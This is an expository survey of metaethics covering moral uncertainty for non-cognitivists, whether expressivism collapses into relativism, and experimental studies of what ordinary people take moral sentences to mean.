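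Julia Staffel took up this issue in a 2019 account of moral credence, or degree of confidence, for non-cognitivists. Staffel considers whether the usual arguments that degrees of factual belief should obey the laws of probability can be adapted to moral attitudes. One argument is that people whose confidence breaks these laws will accept bets that together guarantee a loss. If Ana is 70% confident that it will rain and 50% confident that it won't, a bookmaker can sell her a £1 bet on each outcome for a total of £1.20. Only one bet will pay out, so she is sure to lose 20p. It is much harder to say what would settle a bet on whether buying eggs is wrong, though realists face the same problem.

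Another argument measures how far a person's confidence is from the truth. Suppose Ana is 70% confident that buying eggs is wrong and 50% confident that it isn't. Full accuracy would be 1 for the true claim and 0 for the false one, and we can measure her inaccuracy by adding the squares of the differences:

| Confidence in "wrong" and "not wrong" | Inaccuracy if it is wrong | Inaccuracy if it isn't |
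|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The second pair adds up to 1, as probabilities should, and is more accurate either way. An expressivist can do the same calculation with Gibbard's complete plans in place of the facts, giving an act 1 if it is wrong according to the plan and 0 if it isn't. But we care about being close to the truth because it is the truth, so an expressivist has to explain why Ana should care about being close to a complete plan when she has adopted none.

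A newer reply, in Makins's *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021), explains uncertainty as mixed feelings. Makins borrows Spinoza's remark that vacillation between contrary emotions is to the emotions what doubt is to the imagination. On this view, Ana's uncertainty about eggs is the degree to which her attitudes towards buying them conflict. This gives non-cognitivists a third dimension without adding a belief, since two people can be equally torn whether the matter is trivial or grave. But someone can be ambivalent without being in doubt. A doctor who has to choose which of two patients to save may be certain that she chose rightly and still have strong conflicting feelings about the choice.

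Wolfgang Schwarz has a more drastic hunch, that we should give up non-cognitivism about moral attitudes and accept that people have genuine beliefs, with degrees of confidence, about how acts rank morally. Relativists already treat moral judgments as beliefs, but they have to explain what Ana is unsure of. If her culture's code determines what is right, and she knows that code by heart and has read everything about egg farming, she has nothing left to be unsure about. On Dreier's version, she may still be unsure what her own outlook implies. That accounts for much everyday moral doubt, but not for doubt about whether to trust that outlook.

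## Does expressivism turn into relativism?

Ana can properly say "Torturing babies is wrong" only if her own standards condemn it. Expressivists say this is because the sentence expresses those standards. Relativists who judge a moral claim by the speaker's standards say it is because those standards help make the sentence true. Critics suspect that these are two descriptions of one view. If so, expressivists can't claim to handle disagreement and error better than relativists do.

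### Locke's point about signs

The best-known argument for this suspicion comes from Jackson and Pettit (1998), in *A problem for expressivism*. It starts from John Locke's observation that nobody can make a word the sign of something he doesn't know. Suppose a friend asks you to use the name "Fred" for a certain shape but won't let you see the shape. You can't do it. "Wrong" is a conventional sign too, unlike a gasp or a yawn, so the people who use it must know what it is a sign of. Applied to Ana, the argument goes like this:

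1. English speakers follow a convention for using "wrong". If expressivists are right, the convention is to call an act wrong when one disapproves of it.
2. Nobody can follow this convention without being able to tell whether they disapprove.
3. So Ana sincerely says "Torturing babies is wrong" only when she believes that she disapproves of torturing babies.
4. If a convention links a sentence to a belief in this way, the sentence is true when the belief is true and false when the belief is false.
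5. So Ana's sentence is true if she disapproves of torturing babies and false if she doesn't.

The conclusion is subjectivism, a kind of relativism in which moral truth depends on one person's attitudes rather than a culture's. Jackson and Pettit accept that Ana expresses her attitude, but they think she also reports it, just as someone who says "I dislike George a good deal" expresses dislike by reporting it.

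Expressivists point to "boo", which conventionally signals an attitude but is neither true nor false. Jackson and Pettit answer that "boo" lacks truth conditions only because its link with our feelings is so loose. They compare it to "but", which suggests a contrast between two claims without affecting whether they are true, because the convention for using it isn't clear-cut enough. Moral words can't be that loose, or expressivists couldn't tell us which attitudes their theory is about. Jackson and Pettit even hold that "Shut the door" has truth conditions. It amounts to saying "I command that the door be shut", so it is true if the speaker did give the command.

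Few philosophers have agreed with them about commands. Ridge (1999) gave the example of the question "Have you stopped smoking?" By a firm convention, anyone who asks it expresses the belief that the listener has smoked, but the question isn't true or false. James Dreier offered a logical test in 2004, which Suikkanen describes in *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism*. "Open the door! Therefore, I have commanded something" is not a valid argument, but it would be if "Open the door!" were true whenever the speaker gave the command. Similarly, "Abortion is wrong; therefore, I have at least one moral attitude" is not valid, but it would be if "Abortion is wrong" were true whenever the speaker had the attitude it expresses.

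### The same argument about grass

These examples cast doubt on step 4. Schroeder (2010), in *Does Expressivism Have Subjectivist Consequences?*, explains that it confuses the conditions for saying a sentence sincerely with the conditions for its being true. Expressivists claim that "Stealing is wrong" is related to disapproval of stealing exactly as "Grass is green" is related to the belief that grass is green, so we can test the argument on grass. By convention, people say "Grass is green" when they believe that grass is green. They can follow this convention only if they can tell what they believe, so Ana says it sincerely only when she believes that she has this belief. By step 4, her sentence is true if she believes that grass is green and false if she doesn't, but grass would still be green if she came to think it was blue.

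Jackson and Pettit anticipated the comparison with belief. They agree that someone who says "Snow is white" reports what she believes, not that she believes it. But if moral sentences worked in the same way, "Keeping promises is right" would report what the speaker approves of, which is something like people keeping their promises. Nobody thinks the sentence means that. So the comparison with grass doesn't tell us what moral sentences mean. It does show that step 4 is false, though, which is all expressivists need it to show.

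Jackson and Pettit revised the argument after Michael Smith and Daniel Stoljar objected that agreeing when to use a word is different from agreeing what to use it for. In *Locke, expressivism, conditionals* (2003), they reply that some agreements about when to use a word also settle what it is for. Suppose a witness at a police line-up agrees to nod when she is in front of the man she believes attacked her. She can't then claim not to know what the nod is for. Their revised principle is that if we agree to use a sentence when we believe something and conditions are right for communicating that fact, we use the sentence for that fact.

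The revised principle gives the right result about grass, because the fact Ana wants to communicate is about grass, not her belief. But the argument now also needs the premise that Ana condemns torture in order to communicate the fact that she disapproves, and expressivists can deny this. Jackson and Pettit quote Blackburn's remark that in moral talk we express a practical state, "make it public, or communicate it". But people also make their beliefs public whenever they talk about grass, without talking about those beliefs.

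### An argument without truth conditions

Suikkanen accepts these replies and offers an argument that doesn't depend on truth conditions. It relies on the idea that a statement is correct, as a statement, if it satisfies whatever norms give sentences of that kind their meaning. In outline:

1. Lying is wrong if and only if I can now correctly state that lying is wrong.
2. If expressivists are right, such a statement has no moral facts to match, so I can make it correctly if and only if I can make it sincerely.
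3. I can make it sincerely if and only if I disapprove of lying.
4. So lying is wrong if and only if I disapprove of lying.

The same reasoning works for any other act, so it seems that all and only the acts I disapprove of are wrong. This doesn't mean that my disapproval *makes* them wrong, and expressivists can still say that lying would be wrong even if I felt differently. But they would have to explain a remarkable coincidence between what I disapprove of and what is wrong. My disapproval would also be the best evidence that an act was wrong, which sounds absurd.

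Schroeder replies that "correctly" could mean two things. If it means "truly", expressivists reject line 2 for the same reason they rejected step 4 of the earlier argument. If it means "sincerely", the problem is line 1. I can't sensibly deny that line, because I would have to say something like "Lying is wrong, but I don't disapprove of it." For an expressivist, this is like "It is raining but I don't believe that it is", which is absurd to say but could be true.

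The absurdity also disappears when we generalise. I can't sensibly say "George W. Bush is in Texas, but I don't believe that he is." But I can say that many things are in Texas that I don't believe are there, because I know my beliefs are incomplete. In the same way, I can say that some acts are wrong although I don't disapprove of them.

Suikkanen foresaw a reply of this kind and thinks a difference remains. I know that my belief about the colour of grass would be false if grass were some other colour, but expressivists still have to say what it would be for an act not to be wrong even though I disapprove of it. This is a reasonable demand for an account of moral error, but an expressivist who can explain how Ana might be deeply mistaken, as Gamester and Beddor try to, has already met it.

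### Are Ana and Ben both right?

Critics argue that even if expressivism isn't subjectivism, expressivists must still call Ana's and Ben's judgments equally good, which is what people usually dislike about relativism. Their reason is that both people are sincere and use "wrong" properly, and neither has missed a fact about the rite.

Blackburn replies that "Ana and Ben are both right" is itself a moral verdict. Anyone who says it agrees with Ana that the rite is wrong and with Ben that it isn't. Streumer (2025), in *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, explains this using the minimalist view of truth. "It is true that the rite is wrong" expresses disapproval of the rite, and "It is true that the rite is not wrong" expresses tolerance of it. Calling both judgments true would express incompatible attitudes, so Ana says that she is right and Ben is mistaken.

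Horgan and Timmons give a similar answer in *Expressivism, yes! Relativism, no!* (2006). As Suikkanen reports, they take relativism to be the view that the conditions under which a moral judgment is correct are relative, and they think a minimalist account of truth lets expressivists avoid it.

We can test the reply on a visitor who accepts expressivism, has studied both cultures and hasn't made up her mind about the rite. If her theory implied that Ana and Ben were both right, she could say so without taking a side. But she can't call either of them right until she has decided what she thinks of the rite. She can say that the rite is either wrong or not wrong, so one of them is right, but she doesn't yet know which. A contextualist visitor could look up the two codes and say that both had spoken truly while still undecided about the rite. The reply therefore does separate expressivism from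 contextualism.

We can also treat relativism as a moral view, as Sepielli does. Utilitarians think right and wrong depend on wellbeing, and relativists of this sort think they depend on people's attitudes or norms. An expressivist can reject that as a bad moral view, as Ana surely would.

But the reply doesn't separate expressivism from truth relativism, because truth relativists also deny that anyone assessing by a single code can call both judgments true. Streumer uses a distinction of MacFarlane's to explain what realists find missing from both theories. On either theory, Ana's and Ben's judgments can't both be accurate as assessed from the same standpoint. Realists also want to rule out the possibility that Ana's judgment is accurate as assessed from her standpoint while Ben's is accurate as assessed from his.

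An expressivist can object that "accurate from Ben's standpoint" only means that Ben accepts it, and people can accept falsehoods about the shape of the earth too. The realist will answer that the earth has a shape regardless of anyone's standpoint, while the expressivist can only add another moral judgment about the rite. The expressivist's reply only repeats Ana's side of the argument. It shows that expressivism doesn't imply that both are right, but it won't satisfy the realist, who objects to expressivism itself. Calling that objection a charge of relativism would be misleading.

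### Hybrid theories

Some philosophers deliberately combine the two approaches. On a hybrid theory, "The rite is wrong" both ascribes a property to the rite and expresses disapproval of that property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the idea already appears in Stevenson and Hare, who gave even the most general moral words some descriptive meaning. Recent versions differ on whether the property varies from speaker to speaker.

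Stephen Barker and Michael Ridge let the property that "wrong" picks out vary from speaker to speaker. Suppose Ana disapproves of acts that hurt the helpless for no benefit to them, while Ben disapproves of acts that anger the gods. When Ana calls the rite wrong, she says that it hurts the helpless for no benefit to them, and she expresses her disapproval of such acts. Because she ascribes a property to the rite, words such as "if" and "not" can work in the ordinary way, and her disapproval explains why she is moved to stay away. But when Ben says that the rite isn't wrong, he denies only that it angers the gods, and Ana may agree. The theory therefore has the same problem with disagreement as contextualism, and has to appeal to the clash between their attitudes to solve it.

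To avoid saying that both speakers have spoken truly, Ridge can use the point he made against Jackson and Pettit, that a belief expressed by an utterance needn't supply the utterance's truth conditions. But then he can't explain why moral arguments are valid simply by saying that they preserve truth. He has to start instead from the fact that someone who accepts the premises and denies the conclusion has inconsistent beliefs.

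David Copp, in his hybrid theory, and Daniel Boisvert keep the property the same for everyone. Boisvert would read "Torturing babies is wrong" as "Torturing babies is F; boo for things that are F!" The argument about paying for torture then becomes:

- Torturing babies is F; boo for things that are F!
- If torturing babies is F, paying someone to do it is F; boo for things that are F!
- So paying someone to torture babies is F; boo for things that are F!

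The parts before the semicolons form an ordinary valid argument. Ana and Ben also contradict each other, since she says that the rite is F and he denies it. But *The Case of the Disappearing Semicolon* raises a worry about how people would reason with such sentences. The boo is the same in every line, so the step from the premises to the conclusion doesn't depend on it. And because the boo also appears in the conditional, Ben can't sincerely accept even "If the rite is wrong, paying for it is wrong" if he has nothing against things that are F. Yet people accept conditionals like this all the time without sharing the attitude.

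A theory with a fixed property F must also specify what F is. Suppose F is hurting the helpless for no benefit to them. Ben may know that the rite does this and still say that it isn't wrong. The theory then implies either that he is contradicting something he knows or that his word "wrong" doesn't mean what ours does. Horgan and Timmons raised the same difficulty for realists with their Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, so this kind of hybrid avoids the relativist's problem but has the realist's problem instead.

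### Bedke's relativism without description

Bedke builds a theory on the distinction between *when* and *for* that Smith and Stoljar used against Jackson and Pettit. Consider two rules for "wrong":

- Call an act wrong *for* having a property that the speaker morally opposes.
- Call an act wrong *when* it has a property that the speaker morally opposes.

Both rules permit the word in the same cases. A speaker who follows the rule with "for" describes the act as having the property, while a speaker who follows the rule with "when" doesn't describe the act at all. Bedke thinks "wrong" follows the second kind of rule. On this view, someone who called giving blood wrong would not be misdescribing it, but her sentence could still be *evaluatively* inaccurate. "Cruel" follows rules of both kinds. It describes a person as indifferent to the suffering of others, and it is evaluatively accurate only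 if one morally opposes that indifference.

These rules would give Ana's and Ben's sentences different contents, so Bedke removes the speaker from the rules and pairs each way the world might be with a possible stance of moral opposition. The content of "The rite is wrong" is the set of pairs in which the rite has some property that the stance opposes. Everyone who considers the sentence considers the same content but assesses it by their own stance. A sentence is true if it is both descriptively and evaluatively accurate.

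Bedke's theory is close to truth relativism, but Bedke thinks it avoids a puzzle. If "wrong" stands for a property, the truth relativist seems to say that feeding the hungry has this property relative to some standards but not others, and it is hard to understand how a property could be like that. On Bedke's theory, only evaluative accuracy is relative, and the facts about feeding the hungry are the same for everybody.

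The theory also avoids some of the expressivist's trouble with logic. To think that the rite is wrong is, roughly, to believe that it has some property, which is in fact one that the thinker opposes. To think that it isn't wrong is to believe that it has no such property. These beliefs contradict each other in the ordinary way, so Bedke doesn't have to explain why disapproval conflicts with tolerance. He also has an easy answer to the following argument:

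- Either dogs do not feel pain, or kicking the dog is wrong.
- Dogs feel pain.
- So kicking the dog is wrong.

Expressivists have to explain how two premises that don't straightforwardly express an attitude toward kicking the dog can lead to a conclusion that does. Bedke treats the conclusion as another belief.

However, the theory inherits problems from both sides. Bedke grants that Ana's and Ben's beliefs don't represent the world in incompatible ways, but says that they disagree because she accepts a content that he rejects. Dreier's example about the American President shows that this isn't enough for disagreement. It is also odd that Ana's *thought* describes the rite while the sentence she uses to voice it does not. Jackson and Pettit would see this as a sign that the rule with "when" is really a rule with "for".

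### What still separates the two views

In 1999 Dreier asked what still separates a sophisticated expressivist from a sophisticated relativist. Their formal models don't separate them, because the rules for "and", "if" and "not" work the same way in both. The expressivist Gibbard pairs worlds with plans, while truth relativists pair worlds with codes.

The difference must be in what the pairs represent. Dreier illustrates Gibbard's view with Cleo, who says "Anthony ought to give battle" and thereby expresses a plan. She must have the plan for her statement to be sincere, but not for it to be true. Schroeder uses a similar distinction against the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who had argued that Blackburn's theory makes morality depend on our minds. Peacocke evaluates a moral sentence relative to both somebody's attitudes and the situation under discussion. A relativist who goes by the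 speaker's attitudes can take the result to be what someone with those attitudes could truly say, while an expressivist should take it to be what that person thinks. If "The rite is wrong" comes out false for Ben's attitudes, this relativist must grant that Ben speaks truly when he denies it. For the expressivist, it only means that Ben doesn't think the rite is wrong.

Minimalism about truth makes expressivism harder to distinguish from relativism. A minimalist expressivist will say that Ana's sentence is true, that she believes it, and that the rite has the property of being wrong. We can then no longer distinguish the two views by saying that only relativists accept moral truths, beliefs and properties. Streumer suggests distinguishing them by how they explain the meaning of a moral sentence. Relativists appeal to the *content* of the state of mind it expresses, whereas expressivists appeal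 to the state of mind without appealing to its content.

Relativists can also copy what quasi-realists say. Streumer starts with a theory on which "wrong" ascribes the property of being disapproved of by whoever assesses the judgment. When Ana says "I could be mistaken about whether lying is wrong", a quasi-realist may take her to express approval of being willing to revise her disapproval in light of new information. Streumer's relativist takes her to ascribe to lying a property it has if she approves of being willing to revise her disapproval of it. Relativists can give a similar account of the claim that lying would be wrong whatever we thought. Björnsson likewise argues in *Quasi-Realism, Absolutism, and Judgment-Internal Correctness Conditions* that if such moves succeed, they undermine the traditional contrast between absolutism and both of its rivals.

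Streumer then imagines two communities whose members have the same attitudes, accept the same moral sentences and call the same ones true. Expressivism is correct about one community's language, and Streumer's relativism is correct about the other's. It would be hard to tell which community you lived in. Asking people whether lying is wrong because they disapprove of it wouldn't help, since both communities would give a different reason, such as that lying undermines trust. Watching what moves them probably wouldn't help either. People who call lying wrong disapprove of it in one community and believe that they disapprove of it in the other, but a plausible expressivism already allows for people who aren't moved by their moral judgments. Streumer concludes that the difference may not matter to philosophy and that we could leave it to linguists. A realist could instead conclude that if these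 moves rescue even a plainly relativist theory, something must be wrong with them.

The two theories at least describe self-deception differently. Suppose Ana has talked herself into believing that she disapproves of eating eggs, although she blames nobody for it and enjoys eating them herself. On Streumer's relativism, she judges that eating eggs is wrong, and her judgment is false relative to her own attitudes. If expressivism is right, she only thinks that she judges it wrong, though she could use the same words in either case.

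Streumer's comparison also depends on using the attitudes of individuals. Suppose a third community uses "wrong" for whatever its shared code forbids. The code permits branding babies at the naming feast, and one member knows this but opposes the branding. In the expressivist community, she could call the branding wrong and say that this was true. In the third community, she would have to say that it wasn't wrong and find another word for her opposition. You could therefore tell the two communities apart by listening to their dissenters. Expressivism and relativism become hard to distinguish only when the relativist judges by individuals' attitudes rather than a culture's code.

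## What ordinary speakers take moral sentences to mean

Most expressivists and relativists claim to describe what Ana already means by "Torturing babies is wrong", so what ordinary speakers say about moral sentences is evidence for or against them. Philosophers long assumed that ordinary people treat morality as objective. Mackie thought people were mistaken to do so, and Blackburn tried to explain why they talk as if it were. Pölzler and Wright point out that the evidence for this assumption was surprisingly weak and often came from introspection or remarks heard in classrooms. Since the early 2000s, researchers have been testing it with experiments.

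### The disagreement test

In the standard experiment, two people disagree about a moral sentence, and participants say whether at least one of them must be mistaken. Researchers count "yes" as an objectivist answer. In an early version by Shaun Nichols, John thinks people may hit others whenever they feel like it, and Fred disagrees. About 78% of participants said that one of them was right and the other wrong. The rest chose the answer that there is no fact of the matter and different cultures believe different things.

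A "yes" shows less than the label "objectivist" suggests. If people answered as each theory's account of "wrong" implies, we would expect these answers to "Must at least one of them be mistaken?":

| Theory | Two people from one culture | Two people from cultures with opposed codes |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes |
| Contextualism, with the culture's code | Yes | No, both can be right |
| Truth relativism | Yes | Yes, by whichever code the participant applies |
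| Ayer's non-cognitivism | No, neither says anything true or false | No, for the same reason |
| Expressivism with minimalism about truth | Yes | Yes |

When both people come from the same culture, as participants probably assumed about John and Fred, "yes" counts only against Ayer.

### Robbery and abortion

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, asked 50 Princeton undergraduates whether each of 26 statements about facts, ethics, social conventions and taste was true, false or "an opinion or attitude". The students then learned that somebody had disagreed with them about five of the statements, and said whether that person was surely mistaken or whether perhaps neither of them was. Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 (least objective) to 3. Factual statements averaged 2.91, ethical ones 2.56, conventions 2.00 and taste 1.34. In a second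 experiment, 76 students said whether there could be a correct answer, instead of choosing between true, false and opinion. Ethical statements scored 2.60 and factual ones 2.70, which was not a significant difference.

These averages probably make the students look more objectivist than they were, because the researchers asked about disagreement only where a student had a strong opinion. The first stage also covered more contested issues:

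| Statement | Called it an opinion (experiment 1) | Said there can be a correct answer (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad | 39% | 83% |
| Racial discrimination is wrong | 46% | 79% |
| Giving anonymously to charity is good | 64% | 51% |
| Assisted death is permissible | 90% | 17% |
| Abortion is permissible | 92% | 22% |

Only 13 of the 50 students in the first experiment, and 9 of the 76 in the second, gave the same kind of answer about all eight ethical statements. Students tended to be more objectivist about ethical statements they agreed with strongly, but strength of agreement can't fully explain their answers, since they also agreed strongly with some statements of taste and still called them opinions.

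Some students may have regarded abortion as a personal matter rather than a moral one. In a 2013 study, Wright, Grandjean and McWhite let participants decide which issues were moral. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, participants were still more objectivist about some of the issues they considered moral than about others. Researchers call such people "metaethical pluralists".

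One possible explanation is that people treat agreement as a sign that a moral claim holds for everyone. *Rational learners and metaethics* (2020) describes several experiments in which participants reasoned this way. Those who denied that a claim was universally true still tended to regard very unusual positions as mistaken, which is closer to Wong's limited relativism than to simple subjectivism.

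### Tribesmen and pentagons

In *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suggested that earlier studies found so much objectivism because participants were imagining people like themselves. They compared morality to the seasons. If two people disagree about whether January is a winter month, we will say one of them is mistaken if we assume both live in the United States. But if one lives in Australia, both can be right.

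"Folk Moral Relativism" reports a study of 223 students at Baruch College in New York. The students read about Horace, who kills his youngest child because he finds it unattractive, and about a man who tests his new knife by stabbing a passerby, a case Khoo and Knobe later reused. In each case a classmate thinks the act is wrong and someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students this other person was Sam, who goes to their college. For others it was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students rated their agreement that at least one of the two must be wrong, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

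Five further studies dealt with possible objections:

- The same pattern appeared among 151 students in Singapore, but it was much weaker. Whether the other person was Sam, a Mamilon or a Pentar explained about 4% of the variation in answers, against 16% in New York.
- When 61 students saw all three cases side by side, they still answered them differently, so they apparently didn't regard the difference as a slip.
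- In a study of 118 students, Horace was either American or Algerian. This made little difference, whereas the culture of the person judging Horace made a large one.
- When 88 students considered disagreements with a Mamilon, the average was 3.3 for moral cases, such as robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday. It was 5.5 for factual ones, such as whether Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.
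- A last group of 90 students rated either whether at least one belief must be "incorrect" or whether at least one person must lack a good reason for it. On the first question the moral cases scored lower than the factual ones (2.9 against 4.7), and on the second they scored higher (4.4 against 3.0). The students were therefore not using "incorrect" to mean "unreasonable".

Of the theories in the table above, contextualism fits this pattern best, and the study with the Algerian supports judging by the appraiser's code rather than the agent's. But the case about Horace and the Mamilon is the most like Ana and Ben's, and its average rating was close to the middle of the scale. The individual ratings varied about as much as if the students had chosen each of the seven numbers equally often. So these students are better described as divided than as relativists.

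The clearest relativist answers concerned the Pentars, but those answers may have a simpler explanation. A creature that cares mainly about pentagons may not understand what a knife does to a person. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design to vary whether the alien could understand the harmful action, and found high rates of objectivism.

### Do people think moral sentences state anything?

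Someone who answers that neither person has to be mistaken could be a relativist, but could also agree with Ayer that neither has said anything true or false. The students chose Goodwin and Darley's "opinion or attitude" answer for 62% of the ethical statements. This looks like the non-cognitivist answer, but an opinion can still be true or false, as when someone says "In my opinion, it will rain."

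Pölzler and Wright (2020), in *An empirical argument against moral non-cognitivism*, therefore taught participants the distinction first. They explained that truth-apt sentences express beliefs about facts, including facts about what individuals or cultures think, while other sentences express feelings, intentions, emotions or attitudes and are neither true nor false. Participants practised on examples such as "My pencil is sharp" and "Yikes!" Pölzler and Wright excluded 55 of the 172 people they recruited, for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing or giving confused explanations.

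Of those who remained, 73% said that moral sentences in general are truth-apt. Participants also classified particular sentences that they themselves considered moral, and 76% of these answers were "truth-apt". The lowest figure for any sentence was 62%, for a version of the Golden Rule. When Pölzler and Wright looked only at the 62 participants who had understood the distinction best, the figures rose slightly, to 79% for moral sentences in general and 78% for particular ones.

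This is good evidence that most people don't see their moral sentences the way Ayer did. It doesn't favour realism over relativism, though, because "truth-apt" covered both. One participant who chose it explained that moral sentences "express what the particular culture believes to be true".

The evidence is weaker against Blackburn and Gibbard, who expect people to call moral sentences true. Pölzler and Wright reply that 63% of those who chose "truth-apt" in the general question explained their choice by mentioning facts, beliefs or how things are, and that at most one gave an explanation that sounded minimalist. But expressivists can give minimalist accounts of "fact" and "belief" too. Pölzler and Wright object that this departs from ordinary usage, since people say that a thermometer represents the temperature although it doesn't affirm anything. They add that if every such word can have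 a minimalist reading, hardly any survey could count against expressivism. This complaint is reasonable, but quasi-realists set out to explain why people with only attitudes to express would talk about moral facts, so finding that they do is at most weak evidence against quasi-realism. Pölzler and Wright also tried to measure directly whether people understand "true" in the minimalist way, but one attempt confused the participants, and the results of the other fitted both the minimalist account of truth and its rival.

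Other evidence is more favourable to non-cognitivists. In *Empirical resolutions to metaethical debates*, Jesse Prinz describes a study about Frank, who says he is morally opposed to smoking marijuana but smokes it and feels no shame. Given two explanations, 89.5% of participants thought it more likely that Frank really thinks smoking it is acceptable than that he thinks it is wrong but doesn't feel bad. They would presumably also doubt that Max, who says torture is wrong but doesn't care, really thinks it is wrong. Prinz admits that the participants may simply distrust what people say about themselves, or may take shame as evidence of a moral attitude without thinking that it is part of one.

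### What did participants think the question was?

All these conclusions assume that participants understood the researchers' questions. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, think that most didn't. In their first experiment, Goodwin and Darley asked students to explain why the other person disagreed with them, and excluded only 7 of 102 answers because the student had misunderstood the disagreement. Bush and Moss reread 100 of these explanations and judged that about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral views, while another 44% attributed it to something else. For example, one student supposed that a person who defended the bank robbery must have extreme circumstances in mind.

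People may also say "Both could be right" when they only mean that they don't know which is right. James Beebe asked about two people who disagree over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his 21st birthday. In the United States, 45% of participants said that both could be correct. Beebe and colleagues found similar figures in China (53%), Poland (48%) and Ecuador (53%). Hardly anyone believes that whether Caesar drank the wine depends on one's culture. Bush and Moss think the same confusion could explain why people give "relativist" answers more often about abortion, where opinion is divided, than about robbery.

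Their explanation works less well for the Mamilons, since few students can have been unsure whether Horace was wrong to kill his child. Using the word "objective" doesn't solve the problem. When Bush and Moss asked 57 Americans what it means to say that moral truth is objective, more than three quarters gave an answer unrelated to independence from what people think. About 40% described something closer to relativism.

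A later study shows signs of the same problem. Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra (2022), in *Moral progress, knowledge and error*, asked 409 people, nearly all of them American, whether progress, knowledge and error are possible in an objective sense, only relative to individuals or cultures, or not at all. For particular moral questions, between 28% and 34% of answers were objectivist, about the same as for social conventions. But only 46% of answers were objectivist when the question was whether a person can be in error about such things as whether the earth is flat. Some participants may have said that error was impossible because they thought the answer was too obvious to get wrong.

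Someone who understands the question and gives a non-objectivist answer still may not be a relativist. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Reality and the Empirical Sciences* notes that typical studies offer no separate options for non-cognitivism, quasi-realism or the different kinds of relativism. Pölzler and Wright (2019) offered more options in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, and most of their participants denied that there are objective moral truths. Many made moral truth depend on both their own beliefs and those of their culture, a combination few philosophers defend.

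Another problem is that so many participants were American students. *Moral objectivism across the lifespan* (2016) found that younger people see moral statements as less objective than older people do, so studies of students may underestimate objectivism in the wider population.

People may also choose answers for the impression they make. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants gave different answers depending on whether they were trying to please someone who agreed with them or someone who didn't. But when researchers merely told participants that such a person would evaluate them, their answers didn't change.

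### Do speakers know how their words work?

Even if better surveys showed that most people think moral sentences state objective facts, those people could be wrong about their own language. English speakers say "a big red ball" and not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule. Harman made a similar point about people who judge motion correctly without knowing that it is relative.

Pölzler and Wright assume that the meaning of moral words depends on how competent speakers are disposed to apply them after reflection. Even if they are right, applying a word is different from having a theory about it. Ana is using moral language when she refuses to say that Ben is right or takes back something she said last year, but she is theorizing about it when she classifies moral sentences as truth-apt. If she has to be trained to classify them, her answers may only show what she would think after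 a short philosophy lesson. The disagreement test falls between use and theory because participants apply the word "mistaken", but to an unusual case.

### Describing moral language or reforming it

Some philosophers would rather change moral language than describe it. A reforming relativist can concede that Ana means to state an objective fact, but recommend that she start using "wrong" to mean "wrong relative to a moral code". A reforming expressivist can recommend that she use it only to express her opposition. Surveys of what people mean today don't count against either proposal.

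But reformers can't also claim that their theory fits ordinary usage. If Ana has been trying to state a kind of fact that doesn't exist, they have to agree with Mackie that what she has been saying is false. Their new word also has to work after "if" and "not", so expressivist reformers still have to solve the embedding and negation problems. And they need different evidence, about whether people who adopted the reform would still keep their promises and object to cruelty.

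### One meaning or several?

If people are objectivists about robbery but not about abortion, "wrong" may have two meanings. That would complicate ordinary reasoning, since someone who says "Robbery and abortion are both wrong" would be using the word in two senses at once. Pölzler and Wright's results also don't support a division between fact-stating and attitude-expressing uses, because for each of their ten sentences, most answers were "truth-apt" (they treated the sentence as capable of being true or false).

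People can give mixed answers even if moral sentences have a single kind of meaning. Most people would say that there is a correct answer to whether the Eiffel Tower is tall, and many would hesitate over a man slightly above average height, but "tall" means the same in both cases. A relativist can say that people expect every acceptable moral code to forbid robbery but don't expect every one to forbid abortion. An expressivist can say that people insist more readily on some of their attitudes than on others, and a realist can say that some moral questions are harder to answer or have no definite answer.

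People also differ from each other. In Pölzler and Wright's study, 35% of participants answered "truth-apt" every time and 7% answered "not truth-apt" every time. People from these two groups could presumably argue about abortion without noticing that they have different views of what their moral claims mean.
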